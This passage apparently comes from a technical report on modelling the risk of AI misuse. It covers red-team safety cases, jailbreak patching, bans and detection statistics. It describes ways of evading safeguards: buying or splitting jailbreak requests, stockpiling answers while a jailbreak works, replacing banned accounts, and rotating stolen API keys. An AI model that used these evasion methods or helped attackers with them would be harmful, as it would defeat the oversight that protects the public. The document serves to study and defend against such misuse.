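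The estimate errs toward overstating risk only if the red team is at least as good as real novices. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red-teamers reword or split up requests, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Red-teamers can also choose the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers. Contractors get a bonus for raising the estimated risk, lose their place if they do much worse than the others, and hold no shares in the company. Members of the public can also take part but are paid only for requests they fulfill.

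The test's realism also depends on whether red-teamers know the correct answers. A novice cannot always tell that an answer is wrong and may lose weeks by relying on it. The most realistic test would therefore hide the answers and penalize wrong submissions. The example safety case hides the answers but allows a new submission every five minutes without a penalty. Telling red-teamers the answers would make evasion even easier, but it would solve a practical problem. In a test that runs for months, red-teamers see the same requests again and learn the answers anyway.

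### Bans as lost time

In the hypothetical deployment, the developer suspends, then warns, and finally bans a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests. Identity checks make it difficult to open another account. If the developer actually banned red-teamers, the red-teamers would spend much of their time replacing accounts, and the measurements of jailbreaking would become less reliable.

Clymer and colleagues therefore split the test in two. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but whenever the developer would have banned them, it tells them and adds time to their score. The amount added depends on how long a second red team takes to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the red team cannot try, which might include buying stolen identities. The second test needs repeating only when the identity checks change.

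If a ban comes every 20 requests and a new account takes 3 days to get, evasion takes 0.65 days per request instead of 0.5, and yearly damage in the example falls from $250 million to $204 million. If an attacker can replace accounts instantly through a reseller, the bans don't reduce the damage.

Earlier sections treated a ban as a random event that stops the attacker. The two approaches give different answers even for a single attacker. In the running example, an attacker who keeps all progress and needs 3 days to replace an account loses an average of 3.6 days to bans, which brings the average total time to 13.6 days. The next table shows the chance of success for two levels of patience.

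| Time the attacker will invest | Average loss added to the work | Each ban costs 3 days, at random | First ban ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 14 days | 1 | 0.663 | 0.202 |

Adding the average loss understates the risk from attackers with 12 days, because it misses the one in five who finish before any ban, and it overstates the risk from attackers with 14 days. Modeling the bans as random avoids both errors.

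Modelling a ban as a delay of any kind overstates the risk if some banned attackers give up, lose their progress or are arrested. It can understate the risk if attackers do laboratory work while they wait for a new account, since the ban then delays them less than the test suggests. Treating the first ban as final is accurate for attackers who cannot return, but understates the risk from everyone else. A provider without good evidence on how many attackers return should therefore model bans as delays in its safety case.

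The red-teamer should get notice of a simulated ban when a real ban would have taken effect, not when the first flag went up. Otherwise the test leaves out the enforcement delay, during which a real attacker can keep collecting answers.

Testing safeguards separately can also lead evaluators to credit the wrong one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, found two setups that seemed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the breakdown, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points, while the two added controllers contributed −4.3 and 0. The researchers recommend evaluating the whole path a user goes through. The ban test partly meets this standard, because the main test counts how often each jailbreaking method would lead to a ban. Only the figure for how much each ban sets an attacker back comes from elsewhere.

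### Rapid patching

A universal jailbreak can let an attacker do the work of evading safeguards only once. If it takes one day to find and then works on every request, yearly damage in the example is $690 million, almost as much as with no safeguards, because a day is a tiny part of a project that lasts months.

Measured times are of this order. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says it rose from minutes to several hours. A novice would presumably need longer to find a jailbreak alone, but might only have to copy someone else's.

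Patching can force attackers to spend time on evasion repeatedly, rather than just once. In the hypothetical deployment, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks that it has detected, bought or found online. If each jailbreak works for one day, long enough for two requests, and finding the next takes another day, evasion takes half a day per request. These are the example's original assumptions, so patching alone would lower yearly damage from $690 million to $250 million.

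An ordinary red-team test would not measure this benefit properly, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through all the requests in an afternoon, before the first patch. According to the safety case, a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project also takes time. The test therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

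If jailbreaks are rare, the red team may not find enough of them to show how well patching works. In that case, Clymer and colleagues propose making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving each version to a different red-teamer. Each version is then a separate trial of what happens after a discovery, so the result depends less on luck.

The limit of three answers a day is the weak point. Answers stay useful, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak can ask for everything that day and use the answers over the following months. Evasion then takes only one day again, and yearly damage returns to $690 million. Asking for everything in one day is harder if later questions depend on earlier results, such as when an experiment fails and the attacker has to ask why. The developer would need to know how many of the requests an attacker could write in advance.

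### A universal jailbreak appears overnight

Safeguards can also fail after the assistant is in use. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure to check whether the developer's promise to respond within one month is good enough.

Attempts begin at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. The jailbreak does not change how many attempts begin or when.

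In the published simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who needs one month to respond has two months to notice the jailbreak. Risk doesn't cross the threshold immediately because an attack takes a long time even with an unprotected assistant. Most attempts that end just after the jailbreak appears have benefited from it for only a few days.

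The same calculation for the small example gives the following yearly rates of damage:

| Days since the jailbreak | Yearly damage | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 million | $110 million |
| 30 | $400 million | $260 million |
| 90 | $575 million | $435 million |
| 200 | $700 million | $560 million |

If the developer's threshold is an uplift of $400 million, the uplift crosses it after 76 days, so a one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices within about six weeks. If the threshold is $200 million, the uplift crosses it after 18 days, and the developer can't keep its promise even if it notices immediately. Each developer therefore has to calculate its own safety margin rather than rely on the three months in the published simulation.

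Restoring the safeguards also does not undo the help attackers have already received. If the developer restores them on day 30 of the example, yearly damage peaks at $400 million and is still $350 million a month later.

The weakest assumption is probably that the number of attempts stays the same. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and attackers who were waiting for one might all start at once. The developer may also fail to notice the jailbreak. Its red team searches the internet and black markets, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak alone may never share it.

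The printed pseudo-code for the simulation counts earlier progress twice. In the example, the safeguards reduce an attacker's first 60 days of work to the equivalent of 30, which gives a 1 percent chance of success. If the jailbreak then appears and the attacker works another 40 days at full speed, the total is equivalent to 70 days, which gives a 5 percent chance. The pseudo-code calculates this 5 percent, which already includes the first 30 days, and then adds the earlier 1 percent to get 6. For the same reason, the attacker's chance jumps from 1 to 2 percent as soon as the jailbreak appears, before the attacker has gained anything from it.

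The pseudo-code seems to contain a second error. For attempts that begin after the jailbreak, it measures progress from the day of the jailbreak instead of the day the attempt starts. If the success function is zero for negative times, an attacker who starts 30 days after the jailbreak and works for 10 days gets credit for 40 days. Both errors inflate the estimated risk, so correcting them would make it cross the threshold later. The paper does not say whether the program behind its graph contains them.

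### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing cautious inputs. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm | Faster attacks do not count as attempts |
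| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | The assistant may encourage more people to try |
| Attempts are independent | One attacker's methods may help the next |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It may also make a successful attack more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant | They may split requests into harmless-looking parts or get the hardest answers elsewhere |
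| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more | They may stockpile answers while a jailbreak works |

The third assumption matters less than it seems. If several attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of an exceptionally bad year changes, but the expected damage does not, because it is a sum of averages. Expected damage rises if attackers learn from each other, since each attempt is then more likely to succeed.

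Holding the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed is a more serious problem. If the safeguarded assistant raised the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 15 a year, the uplift would more than double, from $110 million to $235 million. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) let AI affect the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Across their nine scenarios, all four contributed to the increase in risk, and none was consistently the most important. Their estimates are for cyberattacks and rely heavily on the judgment of experts and of AI models standing in for experts, but they give little reason to think that AI affects only the chance of success.

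Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution if a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. Conservative inputs only partly solve this problem, because a developer that always overestimates risk will keep raising false alarms.

They also find the approach hard to justify for harms that need few requests. In the formulas, safeguards lower the risk only by adding E(r) to the attacker's time, so at half a day per request, an attack that needs four answers takes only two days longer. A broad category such as cyberattacks is also difficult, because there are many routes to harm and no single set of requests represents them all. They suggest testing an especially easy route, so that failure on that route implies failure on the others.

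### Critics and later models

No developer appears to have published a safety case that uses this model with its own figures. In 2025, several companies began to say that they relied on safeguards to keep their most capable models from helping people make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, judged the published evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic to be decent but "not a full valid safety case". It also said that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards and that xAI's claims were dubious.

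In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize several safety cases, including the misuse safety case, for giving little attention to how developers build a system. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it fails to crash during tests. For an AI assistant, those decisions would include whether to remove dangerous material from the training data. This is a fair criticism of the safety case as a whole, but it does not affect the arithmetic of the uplift model, because the developer could enter a lower p_pre(t) if different training data made the assistant less useful for an attack.

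The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's objection may apply less to the uplift model than to most of the safety case, because the model can give a result above the threshold. But the model has so many uncertain inputs that a developer who wanted a particular answer could probably get it.

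Later models of yearly risk mostly estimate probabilities instead of time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide an attack into steps, ask experts how likely each is to succeed, and use the AI's benchmark scores to estimate how much it helps. They argue that probability is easier to define across different threats than cost, which has to combine time, money and knowledge, but acknowledge that a cost-based model may give a simpler notion of uplift. Time also has an advantage in a race model because a developer can compare it directly with the speed of detection and bans, whereas a 3 percent chance of success at one step does not show whether a ban could arrive before the attacker completes it.

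Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to their nine cyberattack scenarios but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The nine human experts they consulted on one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This kind of disagreement also makes the uplift model's results uncertain, because the model multiplies everything by two such quantities, a and D.

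*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* represents the conditions of release, such as open weights or access limited to trusted customers, by a single multiplier on expected harm. The multipliers in its examples are the researchers' assumptions, and they rate the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their model. A single multiplier also doesn't show which attackers the safeguards stop. In the small example, the safeguards reduce yearly damage to 36 percent of its unprotected level. They stop everyone who invests 40 days, but attackers who invest 200 days keep 44 percent of their chance of success. If attackers became more patient, a fixed multiplier of 0.36 would be too low, while the time-based model would account for the change.

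There is still no standard method for modeling AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires state-of-the-art risk modeling. It compares the two leading proposals, which are the approach of Murray and colleagues and one based on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other). The uplift model is not one of the two.

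A developer could combine the uplift model with a race against detection. An attempt would then end when the attacker gives up or receives a ban they can't get around. Other bans would still delay the attacker. The identity-check test would need to measure how often people fail to regain access after a ban, as well as how long it takes those who succeed.

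## Which parameters can be estimated, and from what data

A provider would need eight inputs to run a race model on its own service. It already has good data on some of them. For others, most of the evidence comes from paid testers, and there is very little evidence of any kind about the undetectable fraction.

| Input | Who has data | What kind | Real attackers or testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Provider, police, security firms | Bans, outside tips | Real, but only those someone noticed |
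| Work needed | Subject experts, investigators | Expert estimates, timed trials, case histories | Mostly testers |
| Success per request | Provider, outside researchers | Jailbreak tests, request logs | Mostly testers |
| Detection rate | Provider | Ban logs, replayed attacks | Both |
| Undetectable fraction | Nobody directly | Tips, later searches of old logs | A few real cases |
| Enforcement delay | Provider | Times of alarms and bans | Real |
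| Return rate | Provider | New accounts linked to banned users | Real, but only recognized returns |
| Harm per success | Victims, banks, police | Losses and damage | Real for fraud, almost none for weapons |

Enforcement delay is the easiest parameter to measure, because the provider knows when it flagged an account and when it banned it. The estimate must include cases still awaiting review, since an average over closed cases leaves out the slowest ones. Outsiders have much less precise data. In a biology case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a classifier blocked a suspicious grant application in May, and the company finished its investigation and banned the accounts the same month, so the delay was between 0 and 30 days.

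### Ban logs make detection look too fast

Ban records alone give a biased estimate of the detection rate. A provider could average the time from first harmful request to alarm across every account it has banned, but that average would leave out attackers who were never caught.

Suppose the attackers in the running example leave as soon as they finish, and the provider never learns about them. An attacker then appears in the log only if the ban came before day 10, which means that the alarm came before day 8. This is true of 80 percent of attackers. Their average detection time is

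E[D | D < 8] = 1/λ − 8/(e^(8λ) − 1) = 5 − 2.02 = 2.98 days.

If an analyst used the 2.98-day average time to ban among attackers caught before finishing as the average for all attackers, they would calculate a probability of e^(−8/2.98) = 0.068 that an attacker completes an 8-day task. The true probability is 0.202, about three times as high. Logging more bans would not correct the error, because the average would stay near 3.0 days.

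The error is worst for bad detectors:

| True average detection time | Share of attackers in the log | Average in the log | Completion probability from the log | True completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 96% | 2.2 days | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 5 days | 80% | 3.0 days | 0.068 | 0.202 |
| 50 days | 15% | 3.9 days | 0.128 | 0.852 |

The detector in the last row misses most attackers, but its logged alarms come after about four days on average. If the hazard is constant, this average can't exceed four days, because every logged alarm falls within an eight-day window and early alarms are at least as common as late ones.

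Published samples can add a second kind of selection. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough recorded activity to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. This made sense for a study of techniques, but it probably left out many accounts that Anthropic caught almost immediately. If a sample from the running example left out everyone with an alarm in the first two days, the average detection time would be 4.4 days and the calculated completion probability 0.163. Both are closer to the truth than the full log's figures, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

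### Putting the missing attackers back

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has died. Leaving out the survivors would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so survival analysis includes them as censored cases, meaning that they were still alive when the study ended.

For 1,000 attackers in the running example, the provider would count 798 alarms that came in time and 202 attackers who went at least 8 days without one. With a constant hazard, the best estimate of the detection rate is the number of alarms divided by the total time that attackers spent undetected:

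798 / (798 × 2.98 + 202 × 8) = 798 / 3,990 = 0.2 per day.

This is the correct rate. The attackers who finished add nothing to the numerator, but they contribute 1,616 days to the denominator.

If the hazard may change over time, the provider can use the Kaplan–Meier method, named after a different Kaplan from the one who studied terror plots. For each day i, it divides the number of alarms, dᵢ, by the number of attackers still being followed, nᵢ, and multiplies the daily chances of staying undetected:

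S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all days up to t.

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it gives no information past the last day anyone was followed. Data on ten-day jobs therefore cannot show how many attackers would stay hidden for a month.

Both methods require the provider to know that the successful attackers existed and when they started. The provider could look for them in old logs without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider could also run each new detector over past traffic to find attackers the old one missed. Neither search can find much where the provider keeps no content. One platform in the September report used a service that retains no data, partly to hide what its users were asking.

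Paid testers provide cleaner data because the provider knows when each of them started. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a plan to run the company's monitoring on participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find jailbreaks, and measure how well it detects those who get past the blocks. Testers who succeed remain in the dataset. But they have little reason to hide, so the provider may detect them faster than real attackers.

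If the provider can't find the successful attackers at all, the data are truncated rather than censored. A correction is still possible if the provider knows the cutoff. An attacker with an alarm on day d appears in the log only if d is below 8, so the likelihood of that entry is

λe^(−λd) / (1 − e^(−8λ)).

With a logged average of 2.98 days, the rate that fits best is again 0.2 per day. If the provider wrongly believed that attackers need 14 days, it would use a cutoff of 12 days and estimate a rate of 0.30 per day. To correct the detection rate, the provider therefore needs a good estimate of how long attackers need, which is also uncertain.

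The missing attackers also make the estimate less precise. With 50 logged bans and the right cutoff, a rough 95 percent interval for the completion probability runs from 0.07 to 0.56. If the provider also knew about the attackers who finished, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.31. Tracking down a dozen successful attackers would probably improve the estimate more than logging another hundred bans.

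### How long terror plots last

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) gives a careful estimate from poor data. It identifies 35 plots from court records and an earlier study. Seven ended in an attempted or successful attack and 28 in arrests. The end dates were clear, but nobody records the day a plot begins.

For each plot, Kaplan searched the documents for a date before which the plot had probably not begun and a date by which it certainly had. For the plot against the Fort Dix army base, the early date was a firearms training trip on January 3, 2006, and the late date was a scouting trip to the base on August 11. The arrests came on May 7, 2007, so the plot had lasted between 269 and 489 days. The documents contained enough information to calculate such a range for 30 of the 35 plots.

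If the start is equally likely to fall anywhere between the early date τₑ and the late date τₗ, the likelihood of a plot that ended on date τ_c is

[S(τ_c − τₗ) − S(τ_c − τₑ)] / (τₗ − τₑ),

where S is the survival function of the plot's duration. The numerator is the probability that the duration falls within the possible range. This takes care of the censoring.

The data are truncated because the study includes only plots that ended between September 11, 2001 and June 30, 2011. A long plot that began in 2010 is less likely to be included than a short one, because it might still have been under way when the study period ended. Kaplan corrects for this by dividing each plot's likelihood by the probability that a plot with those possible start dates would end within the study period.

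Plots last an estimated 270 days on average, with a standard error of about 40, and 95 percent last between 33 and 750 days. An exponential distribution fits these durations significantly worse than a distribution with two stages, such as choosing a target and then preparing the attack. Although the data cover plots rather than accounts, they are evidence for the earlier suspicion that exponential times describe multi-step projects badly.

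The average duration also gives the average number of plots under way at once. Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 a year, and they lasted 0.74 years on average, so the average number in progress was 3.06 × 0.74 = 2.26. Scaling up to include the five plots without start dates gives 2.64.

A provider could use the same multiplication to estimate how many attackers are active now, but an estimate from ban logs would again be wrong. If 1,000 attackers start each year in the running example, about 16 are active at any time. The log would contain 798 attackers who were active for an average of 5 days each, so the provider would estimate only 11.

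Kaplan's data omit plots that faded away, because they produced neither an attack nor an arrest. As Kaplan points out, the figure of 2.64 covers only plots that would eventually end in one or the other. If as many plots faded as ended in an attack or arrest, and they lasted equally long, the true number under way would be twice as high. For an AI provider, the equivalent is a user who asks dangerous questions for a week and never returns. Counting such users as successful attackers would exaggerate the risk, but leaving them out would understate how many people try.

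### What the banned attackers would have done

Kaplan's figure of 270 days measures the time until an attack or an arrest, whichever comes first, not the time a plot needs to succeed. Four out of five plots ended in arrest. If the police hadn't intervened, some of those plots would have gone on much longer, and others might have led to an attack within a week.

The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis showed in 1975 that when two events compete and researchers see only which came first and when, no amount of such data can show whether the two event times are independent. Any pair of dependent times would produce exactly the same data as some pair of independent times.

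An example makes this concrete. Take the running example with exponential work, in which the alarm comes at a rate of 0.2 per day and completion at 0.1. Suppose the provider suspends every account at the alarm, so that it sees only first events. They occur at a rate of 0.3 per day, and two thirds of them are alarms. The provider is now thinking of leaving accounts open for a 2-day review. Three stories about the attackers it has suspended fit its data equally well:

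| If left alone, suspended attackers would have | Completion probability now | With a 2-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the usual rate (independence) | 0.333 | 0.454 |
| Finished one day after the alarm | 0.333 | 1 |
| Never finished | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The second story is plausible if the most recognizable requests come at the end of a project. The third is plausible if clumsy attackers tend both to set off alarms and to fail. The records are identical in all three cases, but the effect of the new policy ranges from none to disastrous.

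If a provider can find everyone who finished, it can estimate the current completion probability by counting them, even if attacker progress and detection are dependent. The dependence becomes a problem when the provider wants to predict the effect of a change. A provider that leaves accounts open for two days during review can see who finishes in that time, so it can judge what a shorter review would have prevented, but it learns nothing about the effect of a longer one.

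Variation in the delay between alarm and ban would help in estimating how many attackers would finish if they weren't banned. When reviewers fall behind, some attackers keep their accounts for six days after the alarm instead of two, and the provider can see how many of them finish in the extra time. This works if the attackers who arrive during a backlog resemble the others, which is doubtful when a new jailbreak caused the backlog. Deliberately leaving some accounts open longer would be a better experiment, but it would hardly be acceptable when the misuse involves weapons. Testers who keep their accounts after a simulated ban, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, can show what they would have done next, though the result may not hold for real attackers.

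### Counting attackers, returns and harm

The number of banned accounts does not give the number of attackers, because several people can share one account and one group can use many. Anthropic found one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved their traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. A French-speaking hacktivist had no account and worked for a month on stolen API keys, with a tool that rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. Stolen keys also make it hard to establish the date of the first harmful request, because the misuse begins in the middle of an honest customer's history.

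Trends in banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues scored each of the 832 accounts for risk, and the share that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. They say better detection may explain part of this rise. To explain all of it, the chance of catching a riskier attacker would have to have risen about 2.5-fold relative to the chance of catching a low-risk one. That is a large change for six months, so some of the rise is probably real.

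Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a provider could try the same with attackers. Suppose its own monitoring finds 80 attackers, outsiders report 20, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring then caught half of the attackers that outsiders reported. If it also caught half of all attackers, there were 160 in total. This method assumes that the two lists are independent. If attackers who are easier to notice are more likely to appear on both lists, the true number is higher. Outsiders do report attackers to providers. For example, Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from a research group, All Eyes on Wagner.

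Data on the return rate are similarly incomplete, because the provider sees only the returns it recognizes. If it links 20 percent of banned attackers to a new account but recognizes only 40 percent of those who return, half of all banned attackers have returned. Individual cases show how fast a return can be. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya grant application in May 2026, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

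Harm per success is the input the provider knows least about, because the harm happens outside its platform. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response, so the volume of text would greatly overstate the harm. Intrusions are easier to count. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organizations, a success rate of at least one third. But Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable, and a typical attacker may succeed much less often.

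Anthropic concluded in 2025 that it could not ground the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in solid statistics. It adopted a mostly qualitative standard instead, which requires it to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm. The uplift model in the previous section needs numbers for attempts per year and damage per success, and Anthropic's position suggests that a developer would have to make these up for such weapons.

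### What paid testers can measure

Testers provide the best data on how much work an attacker must do and how likely each request is to succeed. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

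The 50-hour average has the same flaw as the ban log because it covers only the testers who succeeded. The other 335 also spent time. If they gave up after 10 hours each, an invented figure, the group worked 3,550 hours for four universal jailbreaks. A group would then expect to spend nearly 900 hours per jailbreak, far more than the 50 hours that successful testers averaged. With only four successes, the share of testers who succeed is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 3 percent.

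The challenge also shows that later answers can still take hours of work after an attacker has a universal jailbreak. Testers who had answered seven questions needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have. On a scale that counts technical details, the jailbroken answers scored about 70 percent as high as an unguarded model's, partly because testers moved on as soon as they passed.

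In an earlier test, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. If discoveries come at a constant rate, this rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above one per 1,000 hours. Neither result transfers directly to the product. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed are smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to break. The UK AI Security Institute's experts, who attack real systems professionally, needed only several hours to break the harder of the two models compared in the previous section.

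A single average success rate also doesn't show how attackers learn. In a distillation case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed. The lab then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger attack. A success rate estimated from the first phase would be far too low for the second, and an average over both phases would be inaccurate for each.

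Providers also grade jailbreaks without measuring them in hours. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The scores help providers decide what to fix first, but a score of 3 doesn't translate into a number of days for a race model. Estimates of uplift also go out of date. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would be worthless now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

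### Combining sparse tests with expert judgment

Security engineers have long had to work with few measurements. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how long barriers delay an intruder. Experts first state how likely they think different values are, and analysts then update those estimates with a small number of timed trials. The usual method, as the paper describes it, is to add up the times for each task and then reduce them to the worst case for a highly capable intruder. That is cautious, but it can make adequate protection look impossible or unaffordable.

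The rate at which attackers find jailbreaks can be estimated by combining expert opinion with test results. Suppose the experts' opinion is given the same weight as having seen two universal jailbreaks in 100 hours of work, and a new test then produces one in 200 hours. The combined estimate is three in 300 hours, or one per 100 hours. The experts' opinion matters less as test hours accumulate. For weapons, it may always matter, because testing stops well short of making an actual weapon.

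*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) supplies parameter values for a complete model of a network intrusion, from a deceptive email to control of power grid equipment. In one version, the chances of success and detection at each step come from experts and published research, and about 4 percent of attacks reach the end undetected. In another, the chance of detection comes from a public exercise in which 12 security vendors tried to spot an imitation of a known hacking group. If six vendors flagged a technique, its detection probability is one half.

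Outkin and colleagues call the first set of values rough approximations, and the second set must also be used carefully. A company usually buys one of the twelve products and uses it at every step of an attack. If the same six products flag each of three steps, half of all companies miss the whole attack. Multiplying the three miss probabilities would give only one in eight, because it treats each step as a new random draw from the twelve products. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it averaged detection rates over several monitors and multiplied the averages across steps.

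### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a provider hires 100 testers to imitate attackers, and its monitor catches all of them in time. The undetectable fraction, u, could still be well above zero. The chance of catching all of 100 randomly chosen attackers is (1 − u)^100, which is about 5 percent when u is 3 percent. If a test catches all n attackers, it rules out only values of u above about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

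| Share of escapes to rule out | Attackers needed, with no escapes |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that it stops at least 95 percent of serious attempts, a provider needs to test at least 59 independent, realistic, full-length attacks and stop all of them. If one attack gets through, the minimum rises to 93. Testing on this scale is expensive but feasible, but the testing required for a threat where one success in a thousand would be too many is not.

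Testing safeguards on many prompts doesn't replace testing them against real attackers. Before releasing its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic tested them on 10,000 examples, made by rewriting 25 biology questions with known jailbreak techniques, and blocked 99.7 percent. Because attackers tend to reuse techniques that worked before, the results should list the 30 or so failures by technique as well as in total.

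Even a much larger test cannot show that the undetectable fraction is exactly zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves a general version of this for repeated attempts at a task, and it carries over to detection. Compare a world in which a share u of attackers can never be flagged with one in which each of their requests has a tiny chance ε of a flag. Over n requests, the probability of any test result differs between the two worlds by at most

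u × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

With u at 10 percent, ε at one in 10,000 and 100 requests, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points per attacker. Even with 100 attackers it is at most 10 points, which is too small to tell the two cases apart reliably. The distinction also matters little for a job of 100 requests.

Confusing an undetectable group with slow detection is a more serious mistake. In the running example, 20 percent of attackers are still undetected on day 8. This fits a constant detection rate of 0.2 per day, but it also fits a population in which 10 percent of attackers are undetectable and the rest are detected at a rate of 0.27 per day. On day 4, 45 percent of attackers would remain undetected under the first explanation and 40 percent under the second, and a provider would need several hundred cases to tell these apart. On day 30, the figures would be 0.2 and 10 percent, and a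 few dozen cases would be enough. But attackers with ten days of work will have finished or been banned by then, so the provider would have to pay testers to continue for a month.

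## How sensitive the conclusions are to the parameters

A provider has to estimate most of a race model's inputs from limited or biased data, so it needs to know which errors would change its conclusions. The simplest check is to change one input of the running example at a time and hold the others fixed.

| Change | Completion probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.202 |
| Detection rate of 0.1 per day instead of 0.2 | 0.449 |
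| Detection rate of 0.4 per day | 0.041 |
| 5 days of work instead of 10 | 0.549 |
| 20 days of work | 0.027 |
| No delay instead of 2 days | 0.135 |
| 5-day delay | 0.368 |
| 10 percent of attackers undetectable instead of none | 0.282 |

With a fixed working time, the completion probability is e^(−λ(C − m)), where λ(C − m) is the detection rate times the number of days on which an alarm would come early enough, here 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Halving the detection rate changes the completion probability to its square root, and doubling the rate squares it. An error in the detection rate therefore changes the risk by a larger factor when the calculated risk is low. If the true detection rate is half of what the provider believes, a calculated risk of 20 percent is actually 45 percent, and a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 is actually 1 in 100.

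A wrong estimate of the work affects the result slightly more because the delay stays the same. Halving the work to 5 days leaves 3 days for a timely alarm, which is less than half of the original 8. Removing a day of delay or adding a day of work divides the completion probability by 1.22. The delay looks less important in the table mainly because the provider has only two days of it to remove. In the EASI example, where the guards' response took up much of the saboteur's time, a faster response helped more than a better camera.

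The undetectable fraction is outside the exponent, so each percentage point of undetectable attackers adds the same amount to the completion probability, about 0.8 points in the running example. If better detection had already reduced the completion probability to 0.001, a 10 percent undetectable fraction would raise it a hundredfold.

### Why a best guess is not a cautious guess

Suppose the provider doesn't know the detection rate and thinks 0.1 and 0.3 per day are equally likely. The average rate is still 0.2, but the completion probability is either 0.449 or 0.091, which averages 0.270. This is higher than the probability at a known rate of 0.2 because the curve is convex, as with varying work times.

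A gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, allows any positive rate. If the rate has mean λ and shape k, the average completion probability is

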